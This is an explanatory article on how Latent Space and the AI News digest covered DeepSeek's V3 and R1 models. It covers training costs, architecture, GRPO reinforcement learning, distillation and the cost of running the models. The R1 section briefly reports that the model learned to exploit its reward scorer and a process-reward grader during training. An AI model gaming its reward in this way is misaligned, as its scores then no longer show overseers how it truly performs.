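# Shawn Wang and Latent Space on DeepSeek V3 and R1

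## Shawn Wang, Latent Space and what they published on DeepSeek

Shawn Wang, who writes online as swyx, founded the company Smol AI and co-hosts Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for engineers who build software on top of AI models. He also edits AI News, a daily digest of discussions in the field. Between 26 December 2024 and the end of January 2025, these outlets covered two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: V3, a general-purpose language model, and R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem in writing before it answers. US technology shares fell hard on 27 January 2025, as Aspan (2025) reported for NPR in *US stock markets tumble as investors worry about DeepSeek*. Most of what Wang's outlets published on the two models came out before that day. It gives a fair picture of what practitioners thought of DeepSeek while it was still a technical story, though little of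 it is in Wang's own words.

Wang's co-host is Alessio Fanelli, a partner and chief technology officer at the venture capital firm Decibel. In *Latent Space*, their listing for the show, the two describe it as a podcast "by and for AI Engineers" and report more than a million visitors in 2023. An AI engineer, roughly speaking, builds products with models that someone else has trained. These engineers want to know what a model costs, what its licence permits and which machines can run it, and the DeepSeek coverage focuses heavily on such questions. It gives less room to geopolitics, which the hosts discussed in an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk carried by Lawfare. They talked about whether western labs could keep their lead over Chinese ones, and about China's position as a "GPU Poor" nation, one short of the processors used to train models.

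AI News (spelled AINews in its issues) is a digest. Software collects posts from Reddit, Twitter and Discord, language models summarise them, and a short editorial note goes on top. The issue on V3 drew on 7 Reddit forums, 433 Twitter accounts and 32 Discord servers, and gave an estimated reading time saved of 548 minutes, or about 110,000 words at its assumed reading speed. An advertisement in AINews' *not much happened to end the year* (2024) offered sponsors a place "in front of 30k AI Engineers daily" and gave Wang's address for enquiries. By June 2026 the digest had become a section of Latent Space, according to AINews' *Sonnet 5 today, and Fable 5 tomorrow* (2026).

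### DeepSeek and the basic concepts

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 and for some years ran it out of High-Flyer, his hedge fund. The company is headquartered in an unmarked twelve-storey building in Hangzhou and employs only about 300 people. These details come from a visitor's notes, which swyx reposted in June 2026 on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, after the original poster deleted them.

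People who read AI papers already knew DeepSeek when V3 appeared. *The DeepSeek Series*, an overview of the company's technical reports, begins with one from January 2024 and then covers V2, the June 2024 model that introduced two of the memory- and compute-saving designs V3 later scaled up. AI News had also covered V2. V3's architecture remained in use for some time. AINews (2026) described DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, as the first major refresh since V3.

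A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are adjusted during training until the model predicts text well. It reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about a word long or shorter, and companies usually charge by the million tokens. When a developer releases open weights, anyone may download the parameters and run the model. Releasing the weights alone falls short of open source in the strict sense, because the developer may not release the training data and code.

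V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses only 37 billion for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 separate blocks of parameters, called experts. A small router picks eight of them for each token, and one further block processes every token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because all the experts must stay in memory in case the router picks them. DeepSeek also did much of the training arithmetic in FP8, a format that stores each number in one byte instead of the two used by common 16-bit formats.

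The chips were Nvidia H800s. In October 2022 the United States adopted export controls limiting which advanced chips companies may sell to China, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips. Slow links matter because a big training run spreads one model over thousands of processors, which must constantly exchange results.

R1 is a reasoning model, a newer kind of system trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Willison (2025), in *105 posts tagged “llm-reasoning”*, describes the idea as improving performance by using more tokens on a problem. OpenAI's o1 started the trend late in 2024, according to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* (2025), and most people compared R1 with o1.

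DeepSeek taught R1 to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which training strengthens whatever earns a reward. It used a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a set of rules scores each one, mainly on whether the final result is right. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer comes out at about +1.73 and each wrong one at about −0.58, and training makes the steps of the correct answer more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. GRPO doesn't need a second network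 to estimate how well the model should have done, as the older standard method, PPO, does.

Distillation is a cheaper way to get a similar result. Developers train one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. With reasoning models, they train the smaller model on the larger one's written chains of thought, and it learns to produce similar chains.

Cheap copies put pressure on prices, which Latent Space tracked with what it called the price–intelligence frontier. The frontier is drawn on a chart that plots each model's price against its measured ability. A model is on the frontier if no other model beats it on both. When a new release is cheaper and better than an existing model, the existing model drops off the frontier, and its owner has a reason to cut the price.

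### The coverage by date

- 26 December 2024: AINews (2024) led with the release of V3 and with how little computing DeepSeek had needed to train it.
- About 19 January 2025: the podcast published Latent Space's *Everything you need to run Mission Critical Inference* (2025), an interview about running V3 with Amir Haghighat and Yineng Zhang of Baseten, a company that runs models for other businesses.
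- 20 January: AINews' *DeepSeek R1* (2025) covered the release of R1, its sister model R1-Zero and six smaller distilled models.
- 22 January: AINews' *Bespoke-Stratos + Sky-T1* (2025) took up two low-cost distillations of reasoning by outside groups.
- 24 January: AINews' *TinyZero* (2025) described a small reproduction, by Jiayi Pan at Berkeley, of the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero.
- 24 January: Latent Space's *Why o3-mini *had* to be free* (2025) predicted a price war in reasoning models.
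- About 25 January: Wang posted a list of resources in the Hacker News thread *DeepSeek-R1*.
- 26 January: the podcast released an interview with Chai Research, a company that runs a chatbot app.
- 27 January: AINews' *DeepSeek #1 on US App Store, Nvidia stock tanks -17%* (2025) dealt with the market fall.

The list dates each AI News issue by the last day the issue says it covers, but the newsletter's archive often dates issues one day later. The market-fall issue, for example, covers 24 to 27 January but is archived under 28 January, so either date may be cited. The Baseten post gives its date only as January 2025. It calls V3 the best open-weight model in the world, which fits a date shortly before R1 came out. Wang's Hacker News comment links to a test result of 24 January and to the TinyZero issue, so he cannot have written it much earlier than the 25th.

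The list leaves out some smaller items. The New Year's Eve issue of AINews had no lead story, but its Reddit summary described many people trying to run V3 at home. On 28 January AINews (2025) noted that Nvidia had regained about 8 per cent. At the end of the month AINews covered OpenAI's launch of o3-mini, including the company's response to R1, and pointed readers to a Latent Space podcast with OpenAI published the same day. Wang's Hacker News comment also links to a 23-minute interview with the Sky-T1 team and announces a live reading group on the V3 and R1 papers for the following Wednesday. The reading group returned to DeepSeek later in 2025, when Vibhu Sapra (2025) explained the training recipe to a conference audience in *From Test of Time to DeepSeek-R1*. Sapra's talk should not be taken as Wang's view.

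### Whose words are whose

Wang is easy to misquote from this material, as the V3 issue of his digest, AI News, shows. According to the opening note, DeepSeek trained V3 on "8-11x less the normal budget" for such models. Much further down, the Discord summary describes V3 as "claiming 2 orders of magnitude cost savings", a factor of a hundred. Someone looking for a striking number could take the second figure and wrongly report that Wang thought V3 was a hundred times cheaper to train.

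Wang did not write that. A label above the Discord summary credits it to OpenAI's o1 model. The editorial figure is also more accurate. The issue compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3 405B, and the ratios between them are far below a hundred. Meta used about 16,000 chips to DeepSeek's 2,048, roughly 8 times as many, and 30.8 million processor hours to DeepSeek's 2.788 million, about 11 times as many.

The opening note is unsigned and says "we", but Wang edits the digest, so it is reasonable to take the note as his editorial line. Everything below it warrants more suspicion. The Twitter recaps are labelled "all recaps done by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best of 4 runs", Claude being Anthropic's model. The model used for the Discord summary changes from issue to issue: o1 on 26 December, the smaller o1-mini on 31 December, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 24 January.

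The Reddit recaps do not name a model, but they are written in the same manner and contain some glaring mistakes. One entry in the Bespoke-Stratos issue reports that OpenAI had launched "Mistral 10V". OpenAI had no such product, Mistral is a French competitor, and the comments under the entry are mostly about Sam Altman's voice and demeanour during a presentation. The original posts, where available, are better evidence of what engineers thought in January 2025 than these summaries.

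Wang's name also appears in the machine-written parts, where it is more likely to mislead readers. The recap in the market-fall issue includes a line that @swyx advised against shorting Nvidia (betting on a fall in its share price). The line is probably based on a real tweet, but it is Claude's one-sentence paraphrase and leaves out any qualifications Wang attached. Another recap, in the Bespoke-Stratos issue, attributes a single sentence on managing computing costs to both Wang and a second Twitter user, so readers can't tell which of them said what.

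Guests on the podcast speak for themselves, but Latent Space endorsed what its Baseten guests said about running models for demanding customers. Its post quotes the account at length and adds, "We think they said it very well". The speaker is evidently Haghighat, since he refers to Zhang by name. Latent Space also disclosed its ties to Baseten. The company had supported the first Latent Space Demo Day, which served as a trial run for Wang and Fanelli working together, and Baseten's Philip Kiely had led a workshop on serving models at the 2024 World's Fair for AI engineers. These ties don't make the engineering advice wrong, but it comes from a company that had something to sell and was on friendly terms with the hosts.

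In a Latent Space post, "we" refers to the publication. The price-war post says it is "truly on the fence" about whether DeepSeek's account of low-cost training was a "psyop". It is fair to say that Latent Space had doubts, but the wording doesn't show that Wang personally had them. The post names him once, in a chart caption that credits swyx with filling in prices where companies had published none, so that work can be attributed to him alone.

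The Hacker News comment is the only item in the list above in which Wang writes as "i". In it, he calls the V3 paper "required preread" and says that improving a base model with R1's chains of thought is "ridiculously easy". The comment is only a handful of bullet points, but it is the best available evidence of his personal view of DeepSeek that month. A post under his username isn't necessarily his own writing, however, since someone else wrote all of the notes on DeepSeek's headquarters that also appear under it.

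## V3: the $5.5 million training figure and the cost of running the model

AINews covered V3's benchmark scores in one sentence, saying they were as good as readers had come to expect from DeepSeek, and called the training details "even better". DeepSeek had used 2,048 H800s for two months at an estimated cost of $5.5 million, which the opening note described as "8-11x less the normal budget" for such a model. AINews then listed techniques, describing most of them in a phrase or two that only someone who already trained models would understand.

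### The techniques

FP8 training headed the list. FP8 stores each number in one byte, which gives it little range, so one unusually large value can make the values scaled with it round to almost zero. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes scaling numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the values passing through the model, so that an outlier affects only its own group. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of a 16-bit run's. AINews was impressed that DeepSeek had managed this without Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, which supports such fine-grained scaling in hardware. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) were less impressed, noting in *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that leading US labs had trained in FP8 for some time.

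Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model runs. For every token in a conversation, a language model stores lists of numbers called keys and values in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. V3 stores one compressed list instead and expands it when needed. This takes 576 numbers per token in each layer, where ordinary attention with V3's dimensions (128 heads of 128 numbers each) would take 32,768. Over 61 layers, at two bytes a number, V3 uses about 70 kilobytes per token instead of 4 megabytes.

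If the router keeps choosing the same few of a layer's 256 experts, the rest learn little and the chips holding them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on giving each expert a small bonus or handicap in the router's ranking and adjusting it after every training step. AINews also mentioned "pruning + healing" of the experts, but DeepSeek describes no such step in its account of V3's training.

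Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict the next two tokens instead of only the next one. In DeepSeek's test on a 229-billion-parameter model, this raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 44.5 to 53.7. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 67.5 to 66.6. Whoever runs the finished model can discard the component that predicts the second token, or use it to predict ahead and produce text faster.

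The synthetic data came from an internal version of R1 that DeepSeek was using weeks before it released R1. R1's answers were accurate but long, badly formatted and often overthought. DeepSeek therefore trained intermediate models to write tidier examples with the same accuracy, and used those examples in V3's final training.

One item on the list is wrong. AINews praised V3 for having "no need for tensor parallelism", which splits each layer of a model across several chips, and added that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had recently called that technique a mistake. In the talk it was referring to, transcribed in *Pre training Is Dead*, Sutskever was criticising pipelining, which puts successive layers on different chips. DeepSeek did avoid tensor parallelism in training V3, but it used 16-way pipelining, the method Sutskever criticised.

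### The arithmetic

DeepSeek calculated its figure of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million H800 GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Spread over 2,048 GPUs, the hours come to about 1,361 each, or 57 days.

AINews did not explain where "8-11x" came from. The most likely source is a comparison with Llama 3 405B, which used about 8 times as many chips as V3 and 11 times as many GPU-hours. Figures in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) support the GPU-hours ratio. The two ratios match the ends of the range, but this explanation is still a guess. Only the GPU-hours ratio is very relevant to a budget, because a chip count doesn't include how long the chips ran.

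V3's mixture-of-experts design could explain most of the factor-of-eleven gap if the two companies trained on similar amounts of text. Llama 405B uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token, while V3 uses 37 billion, a ratio of 10.9, and training computation rises roughly in line with the parameters in use.

It is more doubtful that Llama 405B represents the "normal budget". Epoch AI, a research group that studies computing trends in AI, compared V3 with the smaller Llama 3 70B and found that the Llama model took about twice as much computation and did considerably worse on benchmarks. That is still a good result for DeepSeek, but a less striking one than the comparison with Llama 405B suggests. Patel and colleagues add that, on common estimates, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year, so anyone training a model in late 2024 should have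 expected it to cost less than earlier ones.

### Did DeepSeek report the run honestly?

Some critics of the $5.5 million figure suspected that DeepSeek had hidden part of the computing it used. Others accepted the number but objected to treating it as the price of building a frontier model.

The suspicion that DeepSeek hid some of its computing has little support. Epoch AI checked the claim using the model's design. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens require roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek's chips could in theory have done more than four times that in the roughly 55 days of the main run, so they ran at about 23 per cent of their peak speed. That speed is unremarkable and, if anything, makes the reported cost look high.

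Epoch AI's answer is traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips, so almost every token had to travel to other chips and back at every layer. By Epoch's rough estimate, just sending tokens out to the experts during forward passes would take more than 11 days over the slower of the cluster's two networks. All the trips together could take longer than the entire training run lasted. The estimate is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes 16-bit numbers and DeepSeek sent tokens out in an 8-bit format, FP8. But it explains why DeepSeek worked so hard to overlap communication with arithmetic, and why it limited each token to four of the cluster's eight-chip machines.

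*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that training V3 took about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price for computing than DeepSeek did.

Both checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but outsiders can't verify the amount of training text. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much, the true cost would have been about twice as high, and neither calculation would have revealed the difference. However, the stated amount is in line with other models of this size, and Epoch AI found no evidence of under-reporting.

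### What the $5.576 million leaves out

DeepSeek itself says the total covers "only the official training" and omits earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also uses a rental price instead of the cost of buying and housing a cluster, and it excludes salaries.

The $5.5 million figure includes post-training, the last stage, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. The cost table in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 2.664 million GPU hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for post-training. Commentators disagree about this, and Patel and colleagues mistakenly describe the figure as the GPU cost of the pre-training run. The error hardly affects the total, since the 5,000 hours of post-training cost $10,000 at $2 an hour. DeepSeek does not specify whether those hours include running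 R1 to write the synthetic examples.

The omitted experiments matter far more. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* that labs test ideas on many small models before they risk a big run. His team fine-tuned about 1,000 models to settle the recipe for one release, Tülu 3. He guesses that DeepSeek's pre-training experiments used two to four times the compute reported for V3. He also notes that the V3 paper lists 139 technical authors, and he estimates that DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million a year.

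The amounts below answer different questions, which is how people could quote such different costs for the same model.

| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final training of V3 | $5.576 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, at $2 per GPU-hour |
| Pre-training experiments | $11–22 million | Interconnects' multiple of two to four, at the same hourly price |
| 2,048 chips, bought new | $61 million | Interconnects' price of $30,000 for an H100 |
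| A year of DeepSeek's operations | about $500 million | Interconnects' estimate |
| DeepSeek's servers in total | about $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues' estimate |

The second and third amounts come from multiplying Lambert's inputs, and the H100 price is only a stand-in for what DeepSeek paid for H800s. The last two amounts are for the company and shouldn't be counted as V3's costs. Patel and colleagues say that DeepSeek shares its processors with the hedge fund High-Flyer, and that the two use them for trading and serving models as well as for research. Their estimates also rest largely on their firm's own analysis, which outsiders can't easily check.

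Patel and colleagues call the widely quoted $6 million figure "wrong", and Lambert calls it deceptive to price a model by its final run. Both are right about the headlines. Lambert later added a note saying he was mainly criticizing the public reaction, since DeepSeek had disclosed what its figure left out. AINews should have included that disclosure in its opening note but did not. Its comparison with Llama still holds, because the hours it cites for Meta are also training hours. Adding research costs to V3 alone would make the comparison less fair.

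### "Truly on the fence"

On 24 January 2025, four weeks after the V3 issue, Latent Space wrote that it was "truly on the fence" about whether the cheap-training story was a "psyop", roughly a claim spread to mislead people. It summed up the story as a "$5.5m model trained with box of scrap GPUs with no MCTS/PRM". The word "psyop" has a footnote, but only paying subscribers can read it.

The summary conflates two models. The $5.5 million figure is for V3, but the absence of MCTS and PRM refers to R1. Those are Monte Carlo tree search and process reward models, methods for exploring and grading intermediate steps of reasoning. DeepSeek had not yet published the cost of turning V3 into R1, which Epoch AI estimated at about another $1 million. The company later put it at about $294,000 in the version of its R1 paper published by Nature in September 2025. "Scrap GPUs" was a misleading joke. According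 to Patel and colleagues, an H800 has the same computing power as an H100, though its links are slower.

The doubt is hard to reconcile with the December headline, in which AINews presented the same figure as one of the best things about V3 and gave no hint that it might be false. Publications under Wang's direction took the number at face value in December and would not vouch for it in January. This doesn't prove that Wang changed his mind, because the two statements appeared in different outlets and both were unsigned at the relevant point. The evidence about the training run favors the December position, though that position needed DeepSeek's own caveat.

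The Latent Space post goes straight from this question to a forecast of falling prices for reasoning models. That forecast depends on what DeepSeek charged, regardless of what the company had spent on training.

### Running V3

A business that downloads V3 pays nothing for its training, but it does pay for inference, which means running the trained model. V3 was not a small model, or a cheap one to run. Latent Space discussed this problem around 19 January in an episode with Amir Haghighat and Yineng Zhang of Baseten. It credited Baseten as the first of the newer inference companies to get V3 online.

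Memory was the first obstacle to running V3. In FP8, which uses one byte per parameter, the model's weights take up about 671 GB. A standard server holds eight chips, and eight H100s with 80 GB each provide only 640 GB, so the weights alone don't fit. Eight of Nvidia's newer H200s, with 141 GB each, provide 1,128 GB, which leaves about 457 GB for the KV cache and other working memory. DeepSeek's choice of FP8 was crucial because in a 16-bit format the weights would take up 1,342 GB, too much for either server.

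FP8 caused difficulties too. According to ZenML's *Mission-Critical LLM Inference Platform Architecture*, a third-party summary of the episode, even Nvidia's inference software, TensorRT-LLM, did not yet support the block-by-block scaling that V3 used, so engineers had to write the code themselves. Loading hundreds of gigabytes also made every test slow. One guest described the work as "not complicated, just slow".

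Eight H200s can hold V3, but DeepSeek's own installation was much larger. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes separate groups of H800s for reading a prompt and for writing the reply. The smallest unit for reading had 32 chips, and the smallest for writing had 320, with one expert on each chip. This arrangement makes sense only when traffic is heavy enough to keep all the experts busy. A company with modest traffic could use one H200 server, but it would lose much of the efficiency DeepSeek designed for.

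The hosts had planned to talk mainly about SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Their guests told them that choosing such a program was the easy part. In the passage that Latent Space quotes, Haghighat lists three requirements for production inference and calls each "necessary but not sufficient":

- **Speed of a single copy of the model.** This depends on the inference software, on low-level code for the chips and on techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together.
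- **Scaling out.** One copy soon gets more traffic than it can handle, and the operator must add others quickly. A single data-centre region may run out of chips, so Baseten built a way to spread copies of one model across regions and cloud companies.
- **Good tools for combining models.** Many products call several models in sequence. ZenML gives the example of automated phone calls, which need speech recognition, a language model and speech synthesis, all within about 400 milliseconds.

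Baseten had an obvious interest in this answer. SGLang is free, and anyone could use it to meet part of the first requirement, but the other two describe what Baseten sold. Haghighat may still be right, and DeepSeek's report gives him some support. The company monitored which experts were busiest and adjusted their placement as often as every ten minutes, which involves much more than choosing a program. But DeepSeek was serving its own popular chatbot, so the episode is less helpful to a small company deciding whether it needs all three.

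ZenML reports that Baseten charged for the machines a customer used, while many competitors charged by the token. It also reports that interest in V3 came notably from users of Anthropic's Claude who were unhappy with its price, usage limits or speed. This second claim is a vendor's account of its own sales enquiries, without numbers.

### Baseten again in 2026

Wang and his colleague Vibhu Sapra spoke to Baseten's Philip Kiely and Ali Taha in Latent Space's *The Inference Engineering Masterclass* (2026). The first episode, on V3, had come out around the day before R1's release and about a week before the market fall, when few people outside the field were paying attention. The 2026 introduction places it slightly too late, when "DeepSeek mania was at peak hype". It also calls Baseten one of the "leading kings of inference engineering", so Latent Space and Baseten were still on good terms.

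Kiely recalled that a 671-billion-parameter model had seemed "really huge" when R1 came out, and that it pushed Baseten to adopt Nvidia's Blackwell chips quickly. Eight B200s, the Blackwell chips discussed in the episode, hold 1,440 GB. Engineers had also moved to a 4-bit format, which would shrink V3's weights to about 336 GB and let them fit on the eight H100s that were too small in January 2025. The largest open models had also grown since then. Kimi K3, from another Chinese lab, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 1.4 terabytes even at four bits. In Latent Space's transcript, Wang says that fitting it on a single server takes GB300s, a still larger Nvidia chip.

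Kiely also explained that the number of active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model matters a great deal to someone running it alone on a laptop. In a data centre, however, the model processes many users' requests together, and between them they use almost every expert, so Baseten plans as though all the parameters were active. V3's 37 billion active parameters are therefore a poor guide to the hardware a provider must keep ready.

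In early 2025, Baseten set itself apart from companies that sold shared access to models by the token. By 2026 it sold such access too, and Kiely said demand was growing because customers wanted to try open models before committing to one. Customers with steady, heavy use then moved to dedicated machines. Taha said that at millions of tokens an hour, paying for machines by the hour was usually "way cheaper".

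## R1: an open reasoning model and how easily it was copied

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after V3. AINews led that day's issue with it, calling R1 "o1-level" in the headline and promising an easy way to bring 1.5-billion-parameter models up to the standard of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. R1 is roughly at o1's level, with exceptions, but the small models reach the promised standard in mathematics and little else.

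DeepSeek released eight models. R1 and R1-Zero are the same size as V3. The other six are existing open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, which DeepSeek trained further on text from R1. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. AINews warned that the name "R1" was ambiguous, and one commenter in the Hacker News thread on R1 complained that people everywhere were advertising the small models as the real R1.

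R1's licence surprised AINews. DeepSeek used the standard MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. It also explicitly allowed distillation, so anyone could train a rival model on R1's answers.

### The five training stages

AINews summarised R1's training in five steps. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper released with the models, describes these steps in more detail, as does a later revision.

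1. **R1-Zero.** DeepSeek took V3-Base, the raw text predictor underneath V3, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. The result reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read.
2. **Cold start.** R1-Zero wrote many solutions, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. DeepSeek then fine-tuned a model on a few thousand of these examples, which means training it to imitate them.
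3. **Reinforcement learning for reasoning.** This repeated the first stage's method with an extra reward for staying in one language, equal to the share of words in the right language. The extra reward made the model slightly worse at solving problems, and DeepSeek accepted that for the sake of readability.
4. **Second fine-tuning.** The stage-three model answered a large set of questions several times each. DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct answers and added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks.
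5. **Reinforcement learning for everything.** Rules still scored the mathematics and code, while separately trained reward models scored helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and harmlessness scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the scorer.

The revised paper gives scores after each stage. AIME is a mathematics competition for American high-school students, IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, and in AlpacaEval another model judges open-ended answers.

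| After stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (R1-Zero) | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| 3 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| 4 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| 5 (R1) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

After four further stages of work, R1 scored about two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME. It scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 71.5 to R1-Zero's 75.8. The later stages mostly made R1 better at following instructions and its answers easier to read.

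DeepSeek started both rounds of fine-tuning from V3-Base, so AINews's diagram of the five steps is misleading where it shows each model turning into the next. R1 learned from R1-Zero and the stage-three model only through text they had generated, and did not inherit their weights. DeepSeek was therefore distilling its own models into fresh copies of V3-Base before it distilled into Qwen and Llama.

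AINews made a plainer mistake when it listed "Supervised data, Process reward models, and MCTS" as failures. DeepSeek reported that only the last two had failed. Process reward models grade each step of a solution, but DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was right, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader. Monte Carlo tree search works well in chess, but a language model has vastly more possible continuations at each point, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. DeepSeek added that others might still make either method work. It used supervised data twice in training R1, and in the revised paper described it as "indispensable" alongside reinforcement learning.

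### How GRPO uses the scores

The issue's tagline was "GRPO is all you need". To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. It gave one point for a correct final answer and none for a wrong one, plus a separate reward for putting the reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it had no reliable way to check them.

Suppose two of the 16 answers are correct. The average score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If 14 are correct, each correct answer gets +0.38 and each wrong one −2.65. GRPO therefore reinforces a correct answer much more strongly on a hard question, where correct answers are rare, than on an easy one.

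Training then adjusts the model to make the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over the answers:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A) − βD

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated it. The "clip" term keeps ρ within limits, so once a correct answer has become 1 + ε times as likely, making it more likely brings no further gain. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, which allows an elevenfold increase. The company found that a tighter limit discarded too much of the training signal and a looser one risked instability.

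The last term, βD, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. If the model has become twice as likely to give an answer as the reference copy, D is 0.5 − ln 0.5 − 1, or about 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which makes the penalty about 0.0002, tiny next to an advantage of 2.65. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. Both choices let R1-Zero move a long way from V3-Base.

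The tagline overstates the algorithm's importance, though. In the revised paper, DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO needs less compute and less tuning, which matters a good deal at this scale, but the questions with checkable answers and the strong base model probably mattered more.

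### "Total SFT victory"

AINews was most excited about the small models. It quoted the claim in DeepSeek's paper that the 1.5-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on mathematics, with 28.9 per cent on AIME and 83.9 per cent on MATH, and called it an "insane quote". The model is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. The numbers are correct, and the paper also reports the model's results on other tests.

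| Test | R1 distilled, 1.5B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 28.9 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| MATH-500 (%) | 83.9 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| Codeforces, contest programming (rating) | 954 | 759 | 717 |
| GPQA Diamond, science (%) | 33.8 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming (%) | 16.9 | 32.9 | 38.9 |

This small model is good at competition problems but well behind on science and on one of the two programming tests. Nobody should have expected it to replace Sonnet at work. The issue's quotation includes the words "on math benchmarks", but the headline omits them.

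Even the mathematics result needs careful interpretation. AIME 2024 consists of two papers of 15 questions, so a single question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Every answer is a whole number that a program can check, and DeepSeek used this kind of question to train R1. The small model also started from a version of Qwen already specialised in mathematics, and it could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. GPT-4o's answers are much shorter. On a different set of competition problems, GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and R1 averaged 8,793, according to the revised paper.

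Old competition problems also circulate online, and a model may have seen them in training. DeepSeek addressed this for the full R1 by testing it on AIME 2025, which appeared after training. R1 scored 75 per cent and o1 80 per cent. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of R1's score, though this result doesn't establish the same for the 1.5B model.

DeepSeek tested whether small models could learn to reason without imitating a stronger model by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. It scored 47.0 per cent on AIME. When the same Qwen model was instead fine-tuned on R1's answers, it scored 72.6 per cent, and it also scored higher on the other tests. AINews called this "total SFT victory", referring to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.

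Distillation was the clear winner, but "total" is too strong, because the examples came from R1, which existed only because reinforcement learning had worked on a bigger model. DeepSeek itself concluded that distillation is the economical choice, but that going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also found that reinforcement learning improved the distilled models further, but released them without that extra training.

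### The first copies

Two days later the AINews tagline was "Reasoning Distillation is all you need", and two days after that it was "RL is all you need". Both were jokes, but they reflected what people were copying that week.

Sky-T1, from Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, came out shortly before R1 and does not draw on it. According to AINews, the team collected 17,000 worked solutions from QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. They used a small OpenAI model to tidy the text, discarded wrong answers and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on the rest. The process cost $450, and the resulting model matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, on the benchmarks the team reported.

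Bespoke Labs then used the same recipe with R1 as the teacher. Its model, Bespoke-Stratos, again trained on 17,000 examples, did better than o1-preview but fell a little short of DeepSeek's own 32B distillation, which used 47 times as many. Bespoke also published the examples, which Interconnects called the first meaningful public dataset distilled from R1.

Both projects reproduced the cheap last step, in which a capable model learns to write like a reasoning model, but not the training that produced the teacher model. The $450 does not include the cost of developing QwQ or Qwen 2.5. Both teams also started from the same strong 32B model, so their results were not enough evidence for AINews's claim that the method "seems like it will generalize well".

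In TinyZero, Jiayi Pan attempted the harder part, applying reinforcement learning to small Qwen models on two narrow number tasks. For about $30, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to reason step by step on these tasks, with no teacher or examples to imitate. AINews rightly called it "not a general result at all" but a nice proof of concept.

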